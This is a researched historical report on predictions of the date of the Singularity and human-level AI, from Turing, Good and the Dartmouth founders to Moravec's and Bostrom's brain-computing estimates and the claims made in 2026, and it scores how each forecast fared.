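# Predictions of the date of the Singularity, how they have fared, and why people make them

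## What is being dated, and how a prediction is scored

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world faster than humans can foresee. Since the late 1950s, researchers, futurists and amateurs have predicted dates for it and for several related events that people often confuse with it. Many of those dates have passed, and others are decades away. In 2026, several heads of technology companies announced that the Singularity had already begun.

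Predictions that name the same year may refer to different events, and even those about the same event may give different kinds of year, so anyone checking them has to establish both first.

### Four different events

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work humans can. Most current writers call it "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and some surveys call it "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* gives a typical definition, a future system with human-level reasoning in any discipline rather than one trained in only a few. Definitions differ mainly over which humans the machine has to match, from an average adult to the much harder standard of the best specialist in every field. Forecasters who set a harder standard usually name a later year.

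A superintelligence is a machine that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it outdoes people only at arithmetic.

An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth of machine intelligence that would follow if machines designed better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at it could build a successor that does it better still. AI researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Progress will not necessarily speed up, because each advance also uses up some of the easy ideas. It speeds up if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, and peters out if the average is below one.

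Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in what has to speed up and by how much. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* quotes a 2023 definition from AI Impacts, a group that surveys machine-learning researchers, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does most research and development. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper of September 2026, instead requires years of AI progress to shrink into months or less. One could happen without the other, since AI might improve very quickly while medicine and construction, which have to wait for clinical trials and setting concrete, sped up much less.

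"Singularity" is the loosest term. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, credits Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, with popularizing it in a 1993 essay. Vinge expected machines smarter than humans to drive progress and create still smarter machines, until human models of the world stopped working. The futurist Ray Kurzweil adopted the term in 2005 and added that people would merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer links. Someone could reasonably expect Vinge's Singularity and think Kurzweil's will never come.

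A single forecaster may also give different dates for different events. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* notes that Kurzweil gives about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the merger, so "Kurzweil's date" can mean either year.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who deny that human and machine intelligence lie on the same scale. They say AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. If they are right, machines pass humans at different tasks in different years, and AI becomes human-level only when its last important weakness disappears. That could be long after it has become superhuman at much else.

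### Five kinds of date

Suppose a town is building a bridge, and people ask when it will open. They might get any of these answers.

| Answer | Kind of date | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "It will open in 2031." | Expected year | An opening clearly earlier or later |
| "It's even odds that it opens by 2031." | Median | No single opening; only a long record of such odds |
| "Some time between 2029 and 2035." | Range | An opening before 2029, or none by the end of 2035 |
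| "By 2030." | Deadline | A bridge still closed at the end of 2030 |
| "We're working towards 2030." | Target date | Nothing: a plan can slip without anyone having forecast wrongly |

A headline writer can turn any of them into "bridge to open in" such-and-such a year, and much the same happens with AI.

Medians cause the most confusion. If T is the year in which the event happens, a forecaster's median is the year m for which P(T ≤ m) = 0.5. It need not be the year the forecaster finds most likely, and it is not an average. A forecaster might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 70% by 2100, with a 30% chance that it never arrives. Her median is 2040, but she has no average year, because "never" can't be averaged. A reporter could truthfully write that she thinks human-level AI might arrive by 2030, that she puts it at 2040, or that she isn't confident it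 will arrive this century. For a group, the median is normally the middle answer, so about half the members gave a later year.

Target dates are easy to mistake for forecasts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a target of fully automated AI research by March 2028, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian news report. By contrast, Shivam reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed to a more modest expectation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of the company's research by the same month.

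### Four verdicts

A dated prediction names an event and a year, and falls into one of four categories. It is correct if the event, as the forecaster defined it, happened when the forecaster said it would. It has failed if the year passed without the event, or if the event came sooner than the forecaster allowed. For example, a prediction that no machine will do something before 2050 fails if a machine does it earlier. A prediction is open if the year has not yet passed and nothing has settled the matter early. It is too vague to score if nobody could say what would count as the event, or when time would be up.

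This report scores each prediction by the forecaster's own definition, even when a later reader would have preferred a stricter one. Someone who predicted a machine that passes a particular test gets credit if a machine passes it, even if that machine proves disappointing. Predictions that say "around" a given year get some leeway, but not decades.

Predictions that use "could" are harder to score. GovAI's summary mentions experts who think AI could take over AI research completely within the next few years. This is too vague to score, because "the next few years" has no clear end and "could" allows for it never happening. Adding a year fixes only the first problem. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same paper, mentions projections that AI might carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. If those projects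 still need people in 2029, the projections won't have been refuted, because "might" allows for that too.

Medians get the same verdicts, but a single failure counts for little, because even a forecaster with perfect judgement would see about half of her median dates pass without the event. A long run of failed medians is strong evidence of poor judgement. A missed target counts as a failed prediction only if the person who set it also said they expected to meet it.

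### What has happened by December 2026

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Altman agreed in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful, placing humanity in the "foothills". According to Shivam, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived. He later dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up", according to The Week.

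These people are not all describing the same thing. The Collisons' date is exact to the day, but the figures Stripe gave Kahn are about business. New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the typical new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than the typical new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. These figures are decent evidence that AI has made companies easier to start and grow, but they have little bearing on whether any machine is more intelligent than people. Altman had been more guarded in a June 2025 essay, where he distinguished a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement from a system that rewrites its own code unaided.

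The weightiest statement on the other side comes from 22 people who take the prospect very seriously. On 28 September 2026 they published the paper on automated AI research that GovAI summarizes. According to Exame, they write that the intelligence explosion has not yet begun, though the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. The 22 include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Qubit points out that they signed for themselves and not for their employers.

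They also don't treat it as a sure thing. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists the obstacles they name: too little computing power, parts of research that resist automation, diminishing returns, and slow training runs (three months or more for a large model, according to Exame). The paper also cites modelling in which AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This modelling gives a duration but no starting date, so it can't be scored until the automation happens.

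Nineteen days after the paper appeared, Clark told an audience at the meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that the Singularity was here. He printed the lecture in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). The lecture doesn't quite contradict the paper, because Clark uses "singularity" there to mean AI drastically speeding up science as a whole, which could begin before any runaway loop in AI research. But he relies on Vinge for the definition, and the sentence he quotes from Vinge begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress. Clark's evidence is more modest than that, since he cites only "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, with examples from mathematics, drug design and laboratory robotics.

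There is still real evidence of acceleration. Anthropic reported that, by its own count, its AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level human supervision by August, up from 1% five months earlier. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had written on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn found that mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through them. The latest claims are from the end of November. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, reports a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. If the proof holds up, it will be an extraordinary result, but it covers only one field and a human also worked on it.

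In July, the cognitive scientist Marcus went through the usual senses of the word in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and found none of them satisfied. People can still switch the machines off, have not merged with them, and can still see some way into the future. He was writing before the autumn's results in mathematics, which weaken his case on Good's sense of a machine that surpasses every human intellect. They don't overturn it, because Good required the machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Week quotes, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that current systems still lack continual learning. He likens each to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day at work. He also compares the Singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing.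 If so, some verdicts on whether it has happened may look different in hindsight.

As of December 2026, superintelligence does not exist, and there is no good evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. The status of human-level AI is less clear. Huang thinks it is here, which is arguable on an undemanding definition. But current systems don't meet the definition above, because they don't learn on the job as people do and about three quarters of Anthropic's AI research still needs closer human involvement. So a prediction of human-level AI for any year up to 2025 has failed, unless its author set a narrower test that some machine has met.

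### Who makes the predictions

Most of the dates come from two communities. The first is AI researchers in universities and company laboratories, who publish in journals and at conferences. Many of them have named a year only because they were asked to in a survey. The second is futurists and amateurs, who often made the date their main subject. They worked out their ideas in popular books, on mailing lists such as that of the Extropians (a circle of technological optimists in the 1990s), and later on internet forums.

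The two groups have always overlapped, so the predictions don't divide neatly into those of sober professionals and those of excitable outsiders. Good and Vinge both held university posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer from the mailing lists, co-founded a research institute in 2000 with the Singularity in its name. Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI. In 2026 he quoted a science-fiction writer to an audience of economists and central bankers, within weeks of signing a paper with three Turing Award winners.

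Both communities have now predicted many dates, and some of their critics complain that arguing about the dates took effort away from research on general AI. This report covers how the predictions fared and whether making them was worth the effort.

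## The founders of AI and I. J. Good, 1950–1973

The first predictions of when machines would become intelligent came from a handful of people who worked with the first electronic computers. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed 65 old AI predictions for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Those few predictions are famous, and when writers quote them, they often make them sound rasher than they were.

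### Turing's easy test and his hard one

The first prediction came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes. The machine would then fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed blindly.

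That puts the date around 2000, and the prediction failed because nobody had a program that could keep up a conversation. Computers did have enough storage. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times what the Manchester computer of 1950 could hold, and an ordinary home computer had more than that by 2000. In 2014, about 14 years after the predicted date, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy called Eugene Goostman drew headlines for passing the test. In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot denies that it passed.

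Turing also believed that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction is too vague to score, and only an opinion poll could settle it. Turing began the same paper by calling a Gallup poll an absurd way to study the meaning of "think".

In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance of passing his test with no questions barred. Proudfoot points to this remark in answer to the common claim that he expected a machine to pass without qualification by 2000. His prediction for 2000 is compatible with the remark, because it concerned only five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator, which is a much easier test. The 1952 prediction is still open, and it will fail if a machine holds up under unrestricted questioning before 2052.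 Given how well chatbots converse in 2026, that prediction now looks more likely to have been too cautious than too bold.

He also explained that he published such guesses because conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm as long as the reader can tell them from proved facts.

### Good's four dates

Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, predicted a date for the intelligence explosion itself four times in eleven years.

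The first was in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, which the company printed the following June. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that "a really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½. That gives a range of 13⅓ to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989 counting from 1959, with 1979 as the central year. Because he multiplied and divided instead of adding and subtracting, the range extends ten years after the central estimate but less than seven before it.

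The guess assumed that somebody would build the brain within 100 years, which Good thought "odds on", or more likely than not. His range of dates has passed, so the guess can no longer come true. If someone builds the brain before about 2059, the guess will have been much too early, and if nobody does, its condition will not have been met.

Good wanted the number to judge how much money artificial brains deserved. He listed considerations on both sides. The human cortex has billions of neurons, but electronic parts might soon work a million times as fast and more reliably. Evolution took an immense time to produce a brain, but it is blind and wasteful, whereas engineers can choose what to keep. Programs had already had limited success at imitating intelligence, and people can examine their own conscious reasoning, though not their unconscious thinking. These considerations are sensible, but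 the number 20 can't be derived from them.

Good expected the intelligence explosion to start with a machine costing perhaps $100 million, and thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) gave a single year, 1978, "for what it is worth", and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. This time he argued that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's intelligence would add only a small percentage to that. People could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

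The lizard argument is about how the difficulty is divided, and it includes no rate of progress from which to predict a year. It also fits badly with the successes Good listed in the same essay. Programs could already play draughts and prove theorems, which lizards cannot do, so AI was developing in a different order from evolution.

Good admitted that he might be wrong. In that case, he wrote, people might have to settle for machines that were "fantastically useful" for finding information, translated languages, and produced music and poetry that seemed uninspired compared with the work of gifted humans. This describes the language models of the early 2020s very well. But he thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no such limit.

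Good's best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. By "ultraintelligent" he meant far better than even the cleverest human at all intellectual work, a standard at least as demanding as superintelligence. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He no longer gave 1978 as a date, and for 1980 he now expected only impressive feats by people working very closely with computers, which might attract large grants for further work.

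Good expected ultraintelligence so soon because he saw almost no gap between it and ordinary human ability. If engineers could build a machine of average intellect, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that learned by reinforcement and handled ordinary language with ease. He was wrong about the date but largely right about the method, except that he imagined tiny radio transmitters linking the neurons.

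In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with its dangers. According to Muehlhauser, Good gave the date as "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004.

| Year of statement | Event | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (range 1972–1989) | 20 (13 to 30) |
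| 1962 | Machines that start an explosive development in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of 2000, more probably than not | At most 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 (range 1984–2004) | 24 (14 to 34) |

No such machine appeared by any of these dates. The failure of the 1965 prediction means little by itself, because Good gave it only better than even odds. The other predictions were plainly wrong. Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his expected date by sixteen years, twice the time that had passed. He was right to revise it, since the evidence had gone against him, but having to make such a large change gave him little reason to trust the new date to within ten years.

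### Simon, Minsky and the next generation

AI got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Several attendees, including Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, became leaders of the field.

In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics would credit with considerable aesthetic value. His prediction about general ability, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, is too vague to score.

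Simon's most quoted prediction is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that the original passage goes on to discuss which jobs people would still hold in 1980, which the quotation leaves out. Simon expected comparative advantage to decide this. If a machine is a thousand times as good as a clerk at payroll but only twice as good as a labourer at digging a ditch, and machines are scarce, the firm will use them for payroll and leave the digging to people. Simon thought people would keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problem, and serving customers face to face.

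Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. The passage does show that Simon expected people to keep working. But comparative advantage can keep people in work even when machines could do all of it, and Simon said explicitly that machines would "technologically" be able to. By 1980 they could not, so the prediction failed even if read only as a claim about what machines could do.

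Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016 without seeing it, but he had only called it possible. In 1967 he was bolder, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. That prediction failed. Even if a generation is taken to be thirty years, it ended in 1997, when the best chess player in the world was a machine that could only play chess.

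McCarthy's early view is harder to determine, because the evidence here is a second-hand report of a goal rather than a prediction. Moravec, a roboticist, recalled in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977, McCarthy told a reporter that such a machine would take conceptual breakthroughs and anywhere from five to 500 years.

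### The Life magazine quotation

The most extreme date from these years may be a fabrication. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" (1973 to 1978) there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach added that other researchers thought this was a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

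Minsky denied having said it. Historians of AI whom Muehlhauser consulted said that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context.

Darrach's carelessness elsewhere makes the denial easier to believe. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that the robot could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Raphael said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers throughout his visit.

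This evidence doesn't prove what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky repeating it dates from 1981. Muehlhauser hasn't found a copy of the rebuttal either. Minsky's record as a forecaster should include his 1967 prediction, which he published under his own name, but not the quotation.

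### What they reasoned from

According to a 1983 account by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, great chess seemed to the founders to require intelligence of the highest kind. The founders supposed that all intelligent behaviour rested on a few underlying principles, and that a game with short, exact rules was as good a place as any to isolate them. They could then apply the principles to everything else. On this view, a computer chess champion within ten years implied general intelligence not long afterwards.

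The weak step in the argument is the inference from chess to general principles. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and that plenty of brilliant people play badly. Deep Blue later showed that this inference was wrong. It won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions on specially built hardware, and its engineers couldn't turn that into a machine that understood a newspaper.

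Good worried that a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory", and he suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. He still thought chess programs were worth writing because they shed light on AI without being too difficult.

The researchers also underestimated how hard it would be to learn how people think. Nobody knew, but most of them expected to find out within a matter of years, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. And they thought the hardware was nearly ready. In 1961 Minsky said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could possibly match a human in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. By one comparison, a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer.

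Good was the only one of the group who did much arithmetic, and in 1965 he estimated a cost of a hundred billion dollars by multiplying ten dollars per artificial neuron by roughly ten billion neurons. Nobody in the group, including Good, calculated a date. They based their predictions on impressive early programs and a feeling for how fast the work was going, and they chose round numbers.

### Contemporaries who disagreed

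John Pierce, the research director at Bell Labs, was skeptical. At the 1961 discussion where Minsky praised the IBM 704, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. McCarthy had told him that his picture of computing was static and out of date, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted".

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had also been at Dartmouth. He objected that a computer can imitate any other machine, but only if somebody can describe that machine in full detail, which nobody could do for the brain. In 1963 he wrote that the day when machines might outsmart people was a long way off, if it ever came. Most researchers published nothing about dates. Those who expected slow progress had less reason to announce it, so the surviving predictions probably exaggerate how optimistic the field was.

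The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He found that in game-playing, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition, researchers had quick success with simple cases and then progress slowed. He argued that this happened because the programs worked through explicit possibilities according to rules, while people notice what matters in a situation without checking everything else, and cope with ambiguity without first removing it. A strong chess player, for example, focuses immediately on the interesting part of the board. If Dreyfus was right, more programming of the same kind would not produce intelligence, and the early successes did not show how much work remained.

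Muehlhauser expected to be unimpressed, partly because Dreyfus had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading the original, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He admits he had the benefit of hindsight, and some histories of the field present Dreyfus as badly misinformed. Dreyfus was also careless with words, declaring things impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of his day. The difference matters because modern neural networks run on digital computers but don't work by the rules he was attacking.

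Dreyfus gave no date to score, but his argument was a good reason to doubt Simon's prediction of 1980. Muehlhauser found that people in AI hardly answered him, and often misrepresented him when they did. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) puts some of the blame on Dreyfus, whose hostility to the researchers reduced his influence over them. It also points out that credentials were misleading, since the experts at Dartmouth should by any reasonable measure have been more reliable than an outside philosopher but turned out to be much less so.

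### Few dates after 1973

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realized that the problem was far harder than they had thought. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field, and the British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. American military funding fell at about the same time. A 1972 survey collected the expectations of 67 computer scientists, but after that few experts named a year. For 1971 to 1992, Muehlhauser's collection contains three individual forecasts of human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power rather than confidence in current programs.

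Predictions of dates did not resume when money returned to AI in the early 1980s, so a lack of money alone does not explain the silence. Companies began buying expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mainly about such useful products, and that few people saw them as a step towards human-level AI.

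Embarrassment explains the silence better. Older researchers remembered the 1960s and warned younger ones against overclaiming. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he feared another round of disappointment. In 1984, with the boom near its height, senior researchers held a panel discussion on the danger. Its moderator, Drew McDermott, said that colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years were deeply uneasy and feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster. He urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public before an "AI winter" set in.

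## Dates calculated from the computing power of the brain: Moravec, Bostrom and Cotra

Hans Moravec kept publishing dates for human-level AI after most researchers had stopped. He studied under McCarthy at Stanford in the 1970s and later directed a mobile-robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. His robots stopped for up to fifteen minutes after every metre to process their camera images. Moravec thought the field lacked computing power, whereas McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas.

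In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were 100,000 to a million times too slow to see or hear as people do. He compared AI to aviation, where flight is very hard with a weak engine, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. Similarly, he expected researchers with fast computers to try many clumsy programs and improve the ones that worked. He therefore predicted the date of human-level AI by calculating when computers would be fast enough.

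### From a retina to a year

The calculation begins with an estimate of brain-equivalent computing, the number of operations per second a computer needs to match a human brain. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina because biologists understood it better than any other large circuit in the nervous system. He explains that a retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ operations per second.

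He then scaled this up to the whole brain. In the 1980s he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts the brain at 100,000 retinas, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. Both figures assume that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the retina, which nobody has shown.

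Next, he plotted how much computing a dollar had bought at different times, beginning with people who did sums by hand. The amount had grown roughly exponentially, so he extended the curve until an affordable machine matched the brain. The whole method fits in one formula:

year = t₀ + D × log₂(B / (M × c))

Here B is the computing power equivalent to a brain's, M is the machine's price in dollars, c is the number of operations per second a dollar buys in the starting year t₀, and D is the number of years it takes for the computing power a dollar buys to double.

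In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) set B at ten trillion operations per second. He wrote that if past progress continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The personal computer costs 10,000 times less, which implies 13.3 doublings in twenty years, so D is about 1.5 years. If a $25,000 workstation performed a million operations per second in 1988, which fits Moravec's memory of the prices, then $1,000 bought 40,000 operations per second. Ten trillion is 250 million times as many, or 27.9 doublings, which would take 42 years and end in 2030. For $10 million, the gap is 14.6 doublings, or 22 years, which gives 2010.

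An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the predicted date far less than an error in the doubling time. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power as Moravec thought, the date moves back by five years, and if it needs a thousand times as much, by fifteen. With a doubling time of three years instead of one and a half, the $1,000 machine would arrive in about 2072.

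The formula also has no term for the time it takes to write the program. It gives the year a suitable computer goes on sale, so a forecaster who wants the year of human-level AI has to add a delay or assume there won't be one.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Many readers know Moravec's forecast from a hostile account, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In this dialogue with partly imaginary speakers, a character called Moravec predicts strong AI around 2010. Scott Alexander repeated the date to a large readership in his 2022 essay on biological anchors.

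The book doesn't support this claim. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied below Yudkowsky's essay by quoting the sentence about the two machines, which gives 2010 as a date for a supercomputer, not for intelligence. Other commenters pointed to page 68, where Moravec writes of "human equivalence in 40 years", meaning 2028, and one of them took this as a date for intelligent machines. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went back to the book and thought the phrase referred to the computing power of a personal computer. He found a separate claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

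The book's opening, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, supports the longer period: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." The publisher's description gives forty years for human equivalence. Moravec probably expected computers to match the brain's computing power at low cost by about 2028 to 2030, the first human-level machines around then, and widespread human-level robots by 2038. It is too early to judge either 2028 or 2038 as a prediction of intelligence.

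Moravec's sentence mentioning 2030 is from 1988, which counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion in the same discussion that Moravec might have moved his date after watching ten years go by. Yudkowsky himself, rather than Moravec, expected AI around 2010. In August 2000, a member of the Extropians' mailing list remarked that Moravec's date seemed to slip by a decade with each book. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Moravec Interviewed by BBC*, replied that he had moved his own date from 2030 to 2020 to 2010, "so it all balances out".

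Moravec had been much too optimistic before *Mind Children*. In Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he lists his successive estimates himself.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | About 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort spent on weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
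| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer; a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's two early dates depended on governments paying for AI on the scale of the Apollo programme or the nuclear laboratories. No government did, so the dates didn't strictly fail, but he had badly misjudged what anyone would pay for. In his 1976 essay he stated the condition less carefully and suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He later predicted when ordinary researchers would be able to afford the hardware, which was a better method.

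Moravec's dates for the robots themselves kept getting later. In the magazine article *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and the summary printed above the article gave 2050. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but computing was also getting cheaper faster than he had expected, so the delay came from allowing more time for the work that comes after the hardware.

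### When the computers arrived

The $10 million supercomputer arrived early. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. But AI was still far below human level. That March, the American military held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and none completed more than eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Moravec's own company was building self-guiding vehicles that ran on about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

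The cheap machine also arrived about ten years early. In November 2020 Sony and Microsoft began selling $499 game consoles that could perform ten and twelve trillion operations per second, respectively. Those are peak figures for graphics arithmetic, which is easier to speed up than general computing, but the margin is large enough to allow for that. The most impressive language model of 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, could write fluent paragraphs, but it made facts up and often got multiplication wrong. It was also far too large to run on a console.

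Both of Moravec's hardware predictions from 1988 were correct, but neither machine led to human-level AI. Moravec said that nobody let roboticists use the supercomputers. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued more generally that Moravec treated computing as a prerequisite. On this view, research can start in earnest once the hardware is cheap, and the results take time. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the hardware date only the earliest date for human-level AI, and Moravec's curves don't show how much longer the research will take.

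Moravec was also wrong about what kind of program would work. He expected engineers to design modules by hand for each ability, and he thought neural networks, which Hinton was working on a few doors away at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, were a dead end. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), an Argentine report on a profile in *New York* magazine, quotes him marvelling that a machine could pass the Turing test "overnight" with Hinton's silly ideas. Asked whether his 1988 forecast still held, he said things were more or less on track.

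### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, applied the method to supercomputers and allowed for more uncertainty about the brain's computing power. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower estimate. For an upper estimate, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷. If computers doubled in speed every 12 to 18 months, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper figure between 2015 and 2024.

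Both ranges were correct. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ on the standard speed test in 2018. Bostrom thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, had little predictive power more than about fifteen years ahead. He thought computing power might well keep doubling after 2012, but that nobody could use the law to argue that it would.

Bostrom looked mainly to neuroscience for the software, hoping that researchers would understand the brain's way of learning well enough to copy it. Engineers did later train large neural networks, but mostly without help from new discoveries about the brain.

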